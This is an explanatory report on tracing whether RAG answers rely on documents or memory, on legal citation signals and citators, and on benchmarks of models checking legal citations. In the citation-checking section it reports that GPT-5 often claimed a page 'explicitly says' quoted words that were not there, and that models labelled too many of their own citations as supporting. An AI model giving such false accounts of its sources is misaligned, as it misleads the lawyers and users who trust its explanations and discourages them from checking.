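Other probes predict things that are further from reliance. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compare a model's hidden states with and without a passage and project the difference onto a fixed direction v in each layer:

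score for a layer = (state with passage − state without passage) · v

A classifier using these scores distinguished passages that had supposedly been in the training data from ones that had not, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. Yu and colleagues say this doesn't prove which source an answer used.

The labels are doubtful even for their stated purpose. The "unseen" passages came from Wikipedia after February 2018, but the models date from 2024 and had probably trained on many of them. The classifier may therefore detect how old a passage is.

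*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (October 2025) uses a probe to find conflicts before the model answers. Its system, ProbeRAG, uses GPT-4o to split the documents into single statements and keeps those most relevant to the question. It then feeds each statement to the model, and the probe predicts from the hidden state whether the statement contradicts the model's memory. The developers trained the probe on MQuAKE, a dataset that pairs facts with altered versions. ProbeRAG marks the conflicting statements, and the developers fine-tune the model to attend more to them.

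On questions with false passages, the system raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that exactly matched the passage from 49.0% to 91.7%. The gain comes from the whole system, including the filtering and fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure the probe's accuracy. The probe also classifies statements rather than answers. It can detect that a document contradicts the model's memory, but that doesn't show which of them the model will follow. When they agree, there is no conflict to detect.

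### Heads and neurons that influence the choice

A more ambitious aim is to find the components that carry each kind of information, so that their activity would show where an answer came from. Kahardipraja et al., in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, identified *in-context heads*, which retrieve relevant information from the prompt, and *parametric heads*, which store facts about entities. Changing the heads' attention weights influenced the answers. Some attention heads therefore store facts, which is another reason not to equate attention with reading and feed-forward layers with memory.

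Heads don't keep to one role as reliably as the names "context head" and "memory head" suggest. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that some heads contribute to context and memory at the same time, contrary to an earlier hypothesis that each component serves only one. Fouilhé and colleagues, summarising this line of work, write that heads can even switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. The effect of changing several heads together is also not simply the sum of their individual effects.

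A head's role in one experiment therefore doesn't reliably predict its role in another. If researchers identify a context head using one-sentence contradictions, its activity may mean something else when the model answers an ordinary question from five long passages. They would need to identify the heads again using the kind of prompt they want to study, and check that the heads' roles stay the same when the wording changes.

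Fouilhé and colleagues also examined where in the network the choice becomes visible. They converted the hidden state after each layer into a prediction and compared the remembered capital with the false one in the prompt. In every model family, one answer clearly led only in the second half of the layers. This shows where the outcome becomes readable, but memory and the prompt may both have contributed in earlier layers.

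Some studies examine individual neurons. *Entropy neurons* are feed-forward neurons that change how confident a model's prediction is while hardly changing the order of the candidate tokens. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether these neurons limit copying from the context. They selected 12 neurons in the last layer of Phi-1.5, a small model, and fixed each one at its average activity. Before this change, the model answered "English" when given the statement that Kentucky's official language is Japanese. With the neurons fixed, it answered "Japanese".

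Holding the entropy neurons fixed changed the source of the answer more often than doing the same to nearly all of 100 random sets of neurons of the same size. Still, only 0.4% of answers from memory switched to the context, compared with 0.2% for the random sets. Of the answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% switched to the context. Entropy neurons seem to restrain copying slightly, but monitoring them would give almost no information about where a given answer came from.

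### From prediction to cause

A probe's score can predict whether an answer came from a document or from memory without measuring anything that affects the answer. If answers from documents tend to be about obscure subjects, a probe that detects obscurity will look like a probe for reliance, and it will fail when the model answers from a document about a famous subject. Testing on new data helps only if obscurity and document use don't go together in that data.

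Interventions on activations address this by changing the suspected signal and leaving the text alone. Afendulev and colleagues looked at attention *values*, the information that later tokens retrieve from earlier ones. They averaged the difference in values between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one, which gave them a direction d for each layer. They then gave the models false documents and changed the values during answering:

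new values = old values ± 2d

The steering always went against the prompt's instruction, pushing the model towards memory when the prompt favoured the document and towards the document when the prompt warned of errors. Steering towards memory changed the source of 71% of answers in OLMo-3-7B and 51% in Qwen3-8B. Steering towards the document changed the source of 85% in OLMo and 73% in Qwen. Random directions of the same size changed at most 4.1%, except in the test of steering OLMo towards the document, where they changed 24%.

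This is good evidence that the direction affects which source a model follows when its sources conflict. But reading the same direction during an ordinary answer may not reveal where that answer came from, because the direction, like the models' reports about their sources, may reflect only whether a relevant document was available.

Interventions are also hard to interpret when the document and the model's memory give the same answer. If researchers block the heads that copy "Berlin" from a document, the model may still answer "Berlin" from memory, even if it relied on the document before. They can avoid this by replacing those heads' activity with activity from a run in which the document names Munich. If the answer becomes "Munich", those heads can carry the document's answer to the output. But this reintroduces the conflict between document and memory that researchers meant to avoid by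 measuring unedited answers.

Researchers could validate a probe by recording its output for answers given with unedited documents, then replacing the original answer in each document with several plausible foils and checking whether the probe's output predicted which answers would change. The probe would have to succeed on questions the model can already answer without the documents. The edits still couldn't show whether the model took its answer from the document or only checked a memorized answer against it.

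### Access to the weights

All these methods require access to a model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. Probes and pathway scores require hidden states, gradients require the full computation, and interventions require changing activations while the model runs. These studies therefore used open models, mostly with 3 to 14 billion weights and none with more than about 32 billion.

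A similar open model can't stand in for a closed one, because its activity shows only how the open model would produce the answer. Even with open weights, the model must have generated the answer being studied. Qi and colleagues discarded most of their labelled examples because the model didn't reproduce the recorded answer when they ran it again. Each probe is also specific to one model, so developers have to train and validate a new one whenever they change the weights. Providers could train and validate probes for their own systems, but outside researchers would need access to the same activations to check the results.

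## How do lawyers record whether an authority supports a claim and is still valid?

A passage can fully support a claim even though the source is out of date. For example, an answer that accurately cites a medical trial would pass the support checks described earlier even if the journal has since corrected the result, because those checks compare only the claim and the passage. Most of them also give only a yes or no, which doesn't show whether the passage states the claim outright or merely suggests it.

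US lawyers record whether an authority supports a claim and whether it is still valid. Courts generally follow earlier decisions on the same question, so lawyers argue by citing cases. They check that the cited page supports their statement and that no later decision has overruled, limited, criticised or distinguished the case on that point. Neither check requires access to the writer's reasoning or to a model's weights.

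### One citation, taken apart

Miller (2026), in *Bluebook Signals Explained*, a guide from Georgetown Law's Writing Center, takes most examples from a Supreme Court case about medical care in prisons. The guide cites *Estelle v. Gamble*, 429 U.S. 97, 104 (1976), for the statement that prison officers violate the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment, if they are deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs.

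| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Estelle v. Gamble* | The parties |
| 429 U.S. | Volume 429 of the *United States Reports*, which collects Supreme Court decisions |
| 97 | The page on which the decision begins |
| 104 | The page offered as support |
| 1976 | The year of the decision |

The number 104 is the *pinpoint*. According to Miller, all citations need one except those that only offer background reading. The pinpoint means the support has to be on page 104, so a writer can't defend the citation with a sentence from elsewhere in the decision.

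In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) imagines a case in which page 105 supports the claim that the opinion requires notice before someone is deprived of something, while page 112 discusses remedies. A pinpoint citation to page 112 would name the right case but the wrong page, so it resembles the on-topic errors that automatic judges often miss. Verma found that language models also miss many wrong pinpoints.

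Verma also reproduces an error from a real court filing. The filing cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but attributed to it a sentence about a lawyer's duty to supervise that does not appear in the opinion. Looking up the case in a database would have confirmed that it exists, but someone had to read the opinion to find the error.

### Signals for strength and direction

The Bluebook, the standard manual for US legal citation, lists words, called *introductory signals*, that a writer can put before a citation to show how the source relates to the claim. The table gives the main signals, with examples from Miller.

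| Signal | What the source does | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | States the claim | Officers may not be deliberately indifferent to serious medical needs | *Estelle*, which states this rule |
| See | Clearly implies the claim | Proper medical care for prisoners is important | *Estelle*, which doesn't discuss importance |
| See also | Supports the claim less directly or forcefully | The Eighth Amendment also protects prisoners' dignity | An article on how the Supreme Court came to recognise dignity |
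| Cf. | Supports a similar claim | A broken leg is a serious medical need | A decision about a broken arm |
| But cf. | Supports a claim similar to the opposite | A fear of spiders can't be a serious medical need | A decision that a fear of needles may be one |
| But see | Clearly implies the opposite | *Estelle* gives prisoners meaningful protection | An article on how little it does in practice |
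| Contra | States the opposite | Only physical conditions can be serious medical needs | A decision that psychological needs can be |

Another signal, "see generally", marks background reading, and "accord" adds a source that agrees with the one named in the text.

The signals show whether an authority supports or contradicts a claim and how much the reader has to infer. If a lawyer cites *Estelle* for the claim that a client with a serious medical need is entitled to treatment, the right signal is "see", because the case doesn't mention the client. RAG systems often apply a general document to a user's situation in the same way. An entailment model may accept or reject the citation depending on how strict it is, but either way the user doesn't learn that the claim depends on an inference.

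"See also" reflects both how directly a source supports a claim and how much authority the source has. Miller uses it for the article on dignity partly because an article carries less weight than a court decision. A medical system would do better to record the two separately, since a report on one patient can state a finding as directly as a large trial does but is weaker evidence.

Weak signals such as "cf." need an explanation so that readers can judge the comparison. For example, the writer might add in brackets that the cited court held a broken arm to be a serious medical need. The Alabama Lawyer's *Mixed Signals* warns that most readers won't know what "cf." means. The meanings of signals have also changed between editions of the Bluebook. It dropped "contra" in 1996 and later restored it. In between, "but see" was the strongest negative signal, so readers couldn't tell a direct contradiction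 from an implied one.

Lawyers don't cite every authority to support a claim. Verma had a language model sort the citations in two collections of court opinions and briefs, and the model classed about 70% as direct support for a legal rule. The rest recorded a case's path through the courts or offered background, comparison or contrary authority. Scoring every citation on whether it supports a claim would count many of these as errors. But Verma's description of the background group includes citations marked "see", which Miller treats as clear support, so the share of citations offered as support may be higher than 70%.

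### Labels for later decisions

The text of a decision doesn't show whether a later court has overruled it, so lawyers look cases up in a *citator*, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and labels how they treated it. The main US citators are Shepard's from LexisNexis, KeyCite from Thomson Reuters and BCite from Bloomberg Law. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) traces the idea to the early nineteenth century, when the jurist Joseph Story suggested marking a table of cases with letters such as D for doubted and O for overruled.

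These companies employ legal editors to analyse how later decisions treat a case, as Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, explain. Shepard's has a fixed list of labels with published definitions. Four of them, as Kirschenfeld reports them, are:

- *Distinguished*: the later case has different facts or requires a different application of the law.
- *Criticized*: the later court disagrees with the reasoning or result, although it may have no power to change the earlier case's standing.
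- *Questioned*: the later court doubts that the case is still valid because of something that has happened since, such as a new statute.
- *Overruled in part*: the same court has expressly nullified one or more parts of the decision.

All four count as negative treatment, but their consequences differ greatly. If a court finds that *Estelle* doesn't help a prisoner with a mild cold, it distinguishes the case without disagreeing with it. Demir and Canbaz studied 239 pairs of cases, nearly all with negative treatment. "Distinguished" was an acceptable label for 132 of them, "overruled" for six, and "overruling recognized" for 18. The last label means that the later court notes an overruling by another decision.

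Demir and Canbaz also rank the labels by severity: 1 for a neutral citation, 2 for conflicting authority, 3 for limited or distinguished, 4 for criticised or questioned, and 5 for a decision that a court has invalidated. The steps are not equal in practice, because a criticised case may still bind lower courts, while an overruled one, only one step higher, no longer does on that point.

Citators summarise the labels with coloured symbols. The table combines descriptions from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters' *What is a citator?* and NJLLA's *Three citators*, a test by New Jersey law librarians.

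| Service | Red | Other warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Shepard's | Negative treatment | Orange: later sources question its validity. Yellow: possible negative treatment |
| KeyCite | No longer good for at least one point of law | Yellow: negative treatment, but not reversed or overruled |
| BCite | Negative treatment | Yellow: caution. Blue: distinguished |

The same colour of flag can cover very different treatment. Kirschenfeld examined 116 cases with a yellow flag in KeyCite and found 18 different phrases describing their treatment, including "distinguished by" and "declined to follow by". Shepard's gave 52 of the same cases a red symbol, 20 an orange one and 37 a yellow one, and listed no negative treatment for the other seven. Some of the red symbols came from earlier or later stages of the same lawsuit, which Kirschenfeld had tried to exclude.

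Since 2017, Shepard's has had a "Reason for Signal" link that makes its symbols easier to check. The link opens the passage in the later decision that most influenced the symbol, according to CM Law Library Blog's *Shepard's preview and Reason for Signal? on Lexis Advance* (2017).

### When a court overrules only one point

Suppose a court holds on page 10 of an opinion that the deadline for a claim runs from the date of the injury, and on page 20 that the injured person can claim punitive damages. A later court overrules only the holding on damages. The case now has a red flag, but a lawyer can still cite page 10 for the deadline. A lawyer who relied on the flag alone would discard a valid authority, and a lawyer who has seen many irrelevant flags might ignore a relevant one.

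Kirschenfeld's data include a real example, *Mulhall v. Advance Security*. A federal court cited a footnote on page 589 of that decision and noted that a later case had overruled the decision "on other grounds", meaning on a different question. Shepard's and KeyCite both ranked another decision's treatment of *Mulhall* as the most negative, though that decision had only disagreed with it. Bad Law Bot, a simple program that searched decisions for standard phrases, found the overruling.

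To use a case like this, a lawyer has to compare the point in the pinpointed passage with the one that the later court overruled. The University of San Diego tells readers who see a red flag to find out which point of law is no longer valid and not to use the case for that point. KeyCite now puts a red-striped flag on cases that are invalid on an identified point. In Legal Current's *Thomson Reuters Celebrates 150 Years*, a company employee says that KeyCite now names the specific point. The lawyer still has to read the later decision, because its effect may be wider or narrower than the label suggests.

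A case can also lose its legal basis without any later court mentioning it. Suppose case A relies on a rule from case B, and case C then overrules B without mentioning A. A citator that records only direct treatment won't flag A. KeyCite added a warning for such cases. The Gallagher Law Library's *Overruling Risk* (2018) illustrates it with *Weiss v. Lonnquist*, in which a Washington court rejected a dismissed lawyer's claim because she could have complained to the bar association instead. KeyCite flags the case because it relied on a decision that another court has since overruled. According to Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite Overruling Risk*, the service also brackets the paragraphs most at risk, so readers can check whether they include the cited passage.

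### How reliable the labels are

In 2018, Paul Hellyer compared Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite on 357 pairs of cases in which at least one service had marked the later decision's treatment as negative. He read the decisions to judge the labels. According to Kristina Niedringhaus's review in Jotwell, all three services agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 pairs, or 15%, and agreed on the kind of negative treatment in about 11%.

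The 85% of pairs on which the services disagreed is not an error rate, and it would have been lower if Hellyer's sample had not left out every pair that all three services treated as neutral or positive. Judged by Hellyer's own reading, Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds. BCite's errors probably explain much of the low three-way agreement. The true miss rates may be higher, because the sample also left out negative treatment that all three services had missed.

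The services had more trouble interpreting later decisions than finding them. The sample included four cases that the Supreme Court had overruled. Each service labelled at least one of these overrulings as something less serious, and one service did so for three of the four. Hellyer also found that such mistakes could cause errors in the labels for other decisions.

Some disagreement over labels is legitimate. Demir and Canbaz reused Hellyer's data and removed the pairs he considered ambiguous, which left 329. Of the 239 pairs whose text they could retrieve, 46 still had more than one acceptable label. A second label may be defensible even where the dataset lists only one as acceptable. For example, a bankruptcy court refused to follow a rule from *In re Matthews* because the rule led to unfair results. The accepted label is "not followed", but Demir and Canbaz also consider "criticized or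 questioned" a reasonable reading. Ten of the 239 pairs, however, were neutral citations that a service had wrongly marked as negative.

Other independent tests are smaller. In 17 cases where Shepard's and KeyCite described the same later decision differently, Kirschenfeld judged Shepard's label accurate in 11 and KeyCite's in 9. In one case, a court had listed *Brandenburger v. Thompson* among decisions whose rule the Supreme Court had since disapproved. Shepard's used the label "questioned", which fits, while KeyCite used "disagreed with", although the court was only reporting the Supreme Court's view.

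A difference of two cases is too small to rank the services. Kirschenfeld also had to write definitions for KeyCite's phrases because the company had published none, and the sample excluded cases in which both services used the same label. The New Jersey librarians' test of 30 cases found contradictions within BCite. For one case, BCite's overall assessment was negative, although it had labelled all three later decisions positive.

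These services have changed since Hellyer's study, so his error rates may no longer apply. More recent comparisons come from the vendors and don't measure error rates. LexisNexis' *3x More Analysis with Shepard's®* advertises Shepard's as three times more accurate because it had flags on 94.4% of a set of cases, while KeyCite had them on 27.2%. But Shepard's also has symbols for positive treatment and for cases that only have citation information, so having more symbols doesn't show that they are right.

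Kirschenfeld concludes that a citator alone can't establish that a case is bad law, and certainly not that it is good law. If a case has no flag, it may be that no court has questioned it, or that the service missed the decision that did.

### Supporting, contrasting and mentioning

Scientific citations have labels too, though they record something different. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, use three labels based on those of the citation service Scite:

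- *Supporting*: the cited work provides evidence, methods or findings in line with the citing paper.
- *Contrasting*: the cited work contradicts the citing paper, competes with it, or is a baseline that the paper improves on.
- *Mentioning*: the citing paper uses the work for background, definitions or general acknowledgement.

In 1,746 papers on language technology from 2025, a language model labelled 21% of the human authors' citations as supporting, 19% as contrasting and 60% as mentioning. Its labels agreed moderately with the majority view of three people (κ = 0.60).

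The labelling model received the citing sentence and the surrounding text but nothing about the cited paper. A "supporting" label therefore means that the citing author presents the paper as support, and the author may be wrong. A Bluebook signal also comes from the writer, but a reader can check it against the passage identified in the pinpoint citation.

A collection of the labels attached to later citations of a paper resembles a citator's list. But "contrasting" covers both a failure to reproduce a result and a new program that runs faster than an old one, and only the failure gives a reason to doubt the earlier work. Science also has no equivalent of a higher court, so a later study can contradict an earlier one without invalidating it. The closest counterparts to overruling are journal corrections and retractions, which the three labels don't cover.

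Models may also label too many of their own citations as supporting. Liu and colleagues removed citation sentences from the papers and had six models write replacements, suggest papers to cite and label the intent of each citation. Four of the models labelled 54% to 75% of their citations as supporting. When a separate model labelled the replacement sentences, it classed no more than 41% as supporting for any of the six. Where the original citation was contrasting, the replacement was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases. The models had no retrieved documents, so a RAG system might do better, but these results are a reason to have something other than the answering model assign the labels.

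### A record for RAG citations

Crossref, which registers scholarly publications, points out in its blog post *Introductory Signals* that legal signals already sort citations by type. RAG citations could use these signals together with the citator's labels. The scheme below is only a proposal.

| Field | Legal counterpart | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Pinpoint | A sentence, paragraph or table row, with the document's version |
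| Direction and strength of support | Introductory signal | States the claim, implies it, supports a similar claim, gives background, implies the opposite, states the opposite |
| Status of the source | Flag on the case | No known change, corrected, replaced, retracted, not checked |
| Status of the particular point | Label tied to a point of law | Unaffected, changed, withdrawn, disputed, unknown |

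In an invented example, a trial gave a drug to 400 people aged 50 to 75 and a placebo to 400 others. According to the published article, 12 people on the drug and 24 on the placebo had a stroke, and 8 in each group had serious bleeding. The journal later corrects the number of people on the drug who had serious bleeding from 8 to 20, but the stroke figures don't change. A RAG system retrieves the original article and makes three claims from it.

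| Claim | Passage | Support | Source | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug halved the number of strokes | Stroke results | States the claim | Corrected | Unaffected |
| Serious bleeding was no more common with the drug | Bleeding results | States the claim | Corrected | Changed: 20 cases, not 8 |
| The drug should also prevent strokes in people over 80 | Stroke results | Supports a similar claim, about people aged 50 to 75 | Corrected | Unaffected |

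A support check against the original article would pass the claim about bleeding, the one that could harm a patient. A single "corrected" flag would cast the same doubt on all three claims. If each point had its own status, the system could keep the claim about strokes, correct the one about bleeding, and tell the user that the claim about people over 80 goes beyond the people in the trial.

The two status fields require information that may not be in the retrieved text. A search can return the original article without its correction, so the system would need an index that links each document to later notices and records which findings they affect. A review article that repeats the old bleeding figure would also need a warning, like KeyCite's warning for cases that rely on overruled ones.

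The system also needs rules about who can change a document's status. Only certain courts can overrule a decision. Similarly, a journal's notice can change a trial's status and a company can replace its own policy, but a blog post that disagrees with the trial or the policy should count only as a dispute. For much of the web, no one has clear authority to declare a page invalid, so the status should be "unknown".

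The legal research company Midpage already offers part of such a record in machine-readable form. For each later decision, the record gives a category (negative, caution or neutral), a description of the treatment, a supporting quotation, and whether the later court has authority over the earlier decision. The record covers only court decisions and has no separate field for the affected point, although the description may name it. It also doesn't assess whether the earlier decision supports a particular sentence in an answer.

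Hellyer's results suggest that even trained editors would make many errors in these fields. Wrongly marking an authority "unaffected" is especially dangerous because it gives users a reason to stop checking. Each status should therefore include the passage that justifies it, as in Midpage's records, and the date of the last check.

None of these fields records whether the author relied on the source. A lawyer may remember the rule about prison medical care, write it down and only then look up the page in *Estelle*. The citation is the same as if the lawyer had learned the rule from that page, and a court wouldn't object, because it needs to know whether the authority supports the rule. A model's post-rationalised citation could likewise have an exact passage, direct support and a valid source. A fifth field could record the result of a removal or edit test, but most citations would be marked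 "not tested".

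## Can models check legal citations for support and validity?

A trained reader would have to fill in a record like the one proposed above for every citation, so the scheme is practical only if models can do most of the work. Current models nearly always notice when a citation names an unrelated case. They miss many citations that name the right case but the wrong page, and they are only moderately good at recognising how a later court treated a decision.

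*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh and colleagues, tested legal research tools after Casetext had advertised RAG as "eliminating" hallucinations and LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. It is now mainly of historical interest, because the products it covered are more than two years old. The later studies described here measure how well general-purpose models check citations, interpret later decisions and avoid citing overruled cases, but they don't test the current versions of those products.

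### The right case and the wrong page

Verma took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to a court. The test used only citations offered as direct support for a legal rule and treated the originals as correct. Verma then corrupted copies of them in three ways:

- replace the citation with one to an unrelated case;
- replace it with another case cited earlier in the same document (possible only for the court opinions);
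- keep the case and change only the pinpoint page.

A model received the paragraph with the citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or of the whole decision if the citation had no pinpoint. It had to classify the citation as "on point" or not and give a reason. The model didn't have to look anything up, because even a citation to the wrong page came with that page's text.

Verma ran thirteen models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows five of the fourteen resulting configurations. A false alarm is a valid citation that the model rejected.

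| Model | Opinions: unrelated case caught | Opinions: case from same document caught | Opinions: wrong page caught | Opinions: false alarms | Briefs: wrong page caught | Briefs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
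| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

Across all fourteen configurations, models caught 93% to 100% of the swaps to an unrelated case. They caught 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of the wrong pages in opinions, up from 48.5%, and its false alarms fell slightly.

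GPT-4o caught the most wrong page citations in court opinions, but it also rejected a third of the valid citations. Suppose a law firm checks 1,000 citations, of which 50 point to the wrong page. At the rates for court opinions, GPT-5 would catch 28 of the 50 errors and also flag 110 good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch 18 errors and flag 39 good citations. With either model, a lawyer reviewing the flagged citations would find more than twice as many good ones as bad, and many errors would go undetected.

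Every model did better on briefs than on opinions, by 12 to 26 percentage points. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, so a wrong page is easier to notice, but did not test this. The briefs contained only 145 case citations with a pinpoint, so differences of a few points between models on them mean little.

Some of the corrupted citations may still have been valid, because a neighbouring page can continue the same discussion. Three legal analysts judged small samples without seeing the expected labels and agreed with those labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. A perfect checker might therefore appear to miss some errors, though probably not 40% of them.

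### Casino competition in Atlantic City

In one test passage, a court describes the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a rule about warnings that accompany optimistic statements to investors. The court quotes the statement in *Rubinstein v. Collins* that the doctrine "merely reflects the unremarkable proposition that statements must be analyzed in context", and notes that *Rubinstein* cites page 364 of an earlier decision, *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*. Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371.

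Page 371 describes how many casinos compete for customers in Atlantic City. GPT-5 received that text and accepted the citation anyway. It reported that the case "explicitly says" that "we must consider an alleged misrepresentation within the context in which it was communicated", but those words are not on the page.

In about two thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed, its explanation included a false report of this kind. A lawyer who reads "the page expressly states" has little reason to open the page, so the explanation makes the error harder to find. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page cited for a passage containing a quotation, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time, which an ordinary text search would have shown.

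Verma calls these reports fabricated, but some may come from memory. In another case, the passage cited *SEC v. Chenery*, and Verma had changed the page from 462 to 457. GPT-5 reported finding on the page that an agency need not justify its decision "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement". That phrase is in the *Chenery* opinion, one of the best-known in US administrative law. GPT-5 could have recalled it from training and credited it to the page it had been given, the same error these checkers are supposed to help detect. Testing the models on little-known or newly published opinions would help show how often this happens.

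### An instruction to check the page

Verma then gave the models a stricter prompt. It told them to confirm that any quoted words appear in the supplied text, to judge the specific page and not the case in general, and not to claim that a page states something unless the words or a close paraphrase are there. It also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. These are some of the results for court opinions:

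| Model | Wrong page caught, standard prompt | Wrong page caught, stricter prompt | False alarms, standard prompt | False alarms, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 66.2% | 11.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |

With the prompt, all the models caught more wrong pages, by 10 to 28 points in opinions and 7 to 36 points in briefs. They also all raised more false alarms, by 1 to 25 points. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical overall but not more selective.

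That describes Gemini 2.5 Flash well, since its false alarms rose by more than its detections. It doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.6, whose detection of wrong pages rose 15 points while its false alarms rose one point. In briefs, its detections rose 23 points and its false alarms less than two. The standard prompt apparently didn't make clear what a model like this should check.

The rule about quotations may have caused some false alarms. In the casino example, the quoted sentence comes from *Rubinstein*, which cites the Trump decision for the same idea. The sentence needn't appear in the Trump decision, so a model that followed the rule strictly might reject even the correct page. A text search would make the same mistake unless the software first identified the quoted source.

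### A small test with related cases

A wrong citation should be harder to catch when the substituted case is legally related to the original than when it is chosen at random. When a paragraph correctly cited case A, and case A distinguished or criticised case B, Verma replaced the citation to A with one to B. Verma also had models check valid citations to cases in this kind of relationship.

| Set | Examples | Result across the models, standard prompt |
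|---|---|---|
| Distinguished, wrongly cited | 33–35 | 71% to 100% caught |
| Criticised, wrongly cited | 34–37 | 68% to 95% caught |
| Distinguished, validly cited | 24–27 | 0% to 74% false alarms |
| Criticised, validly cited | 17–18 | 0% to 76% false alarms |

Verma suggests that these replacements may be even harder to detect than wrong pages. The figures don't support that for court opinions, where no model caught more than 61% of the wrong pages. The false alarms are more worrying, but they vary widely between models. GPT-4o rejected about three quarters of the valid citations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected none. With 17 examples in a set, a single error changes the rate by about six points.

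The test doesn't show whether models understand what it means to distinguish or criticise a case. A model could reject B simply because B's text doesn't support the claim.

### Contradicted or merely missing

Verma's yes-or-no question groups pages that contradict a claim with pages that don't mention it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, separate the two. They had a language model describe the holdings of 85 decisions by New York's highest court, in the style of the short notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation. The model then altered these descriptions, which gave 3,396 claims. The decisions support a quarter of the claims, contradict half and don't mention the remaining quarter.

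Some contradicted claims reverse the outcome or attribute the majority's view to a dissenting judge. Others change a condition, such as turning "admissible if" into "admissible regardless of". The claims not found in the decision add plausible details, such as a sentence length the court didn't mention, an argument it didn't address, or a precedent it didn't cite.

The best of seven models classified up to 97% of the claims correctly when given the full decision. Invented precedents lowered performance the most. Missing support was harder to detect than contradiction, plausibly because a model can reject a contradicted claim after finding one conflicting sentence but has to check the whole decision to establish that support is missing.

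Demir and Canbaz's 97% result doesn't necessarily conflict with Verma's, because the tasks differ. They asked whether a claim fits anywhere in a decision, so a wrong page number can't affect the answer. A model also wrote the false claims, and its alterations may be easier to spot than errors in real filings.

A RAG system should correct or withdraw a claim that the cited source contradicts. If the source doesn't mention the claim, the claim may still be true, and the system could search for another source.

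### When the checker has to find the case

In practice, checkers have to find the right text themselves. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave models search tools, including access to CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. They identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and used the errors in such filings to design a test with 1,300 short texts. Most are excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and half of these excerpts contain a planted error. The other 300 texts are language models' statements of what a case decided.

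| Checker | Errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and search tools | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 with tools found the most errors, but three of every five of its flags were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running Claude as an agent, missed more errors, but about three quarters of its flags were correct. A court that wants to screen filings with little effort might prefer Claude Code, while a lawyer about to file a brief might accept GPT-5's false alarms to catch more errors.

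GPT-5's success also depended on the kind of error. With tools, it found 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misrepresented decisions and 52.8% of wrong pinpoints. The rate for quotations was probably high because the agent could search an opinion for the exact words. In Verma's test, GPT-5 had no such tool and often failed to notice that a quotation was absent.

The low rate for pinpoints resembles Verma's result, but at least part of the cause is different. Page numbers often exist only in the commercial databases, and 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Verma gave the models the page, so the failures there came from how the models read it. Better models might fix those failures, but they still couldn't check page numbers that are missing from their sources.

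Missing data also caused false alarms. The test included 132 valid citations that a CourtListener lookup didn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, often after looking elsewhere. The sensible label for such a citation is "not checked", but a yes-or-no test doesn't allow it. CourtListener, a free database, also doesn't show whether a decision is still good law, so even a model that checked support perfectly would need another source to check validity.

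The agents did find more than ten genuine mistakes in the original briefs, written by lawyers before these models existed.

### How a later court treated a case

Judging validity means reading a later decision to see how it affects the earlier one. Demir and Canbaz tested four models on the 239 pairs of cases described earlier, using both the citators' detailed labels and their own five broader groups. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any acceptable label.

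Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with the five groups, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini did best with the detailed labels, at 67.7%. As a baseline for the five groups, a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would be right 65% of the time, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 pairs. With the detailed labels, always answering "distinguished" would give 55%.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. If a court has overruled a case, labelling it "distinguished" is worse than labelling it "criticised", because the reader is more likely to go on relying on it. Demir and Canbaz therefore used their five-step severity ranking to compute

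average severity error = average of |severity of the model's label − severity of the correct label|

Labelling an invalidated case (5) as distinguished (3) adds an error of 2, while labelling it as criticised (4) adds 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average error with the five groups, 0.39. The other models' averages ranged from 0.51 to 0.71.

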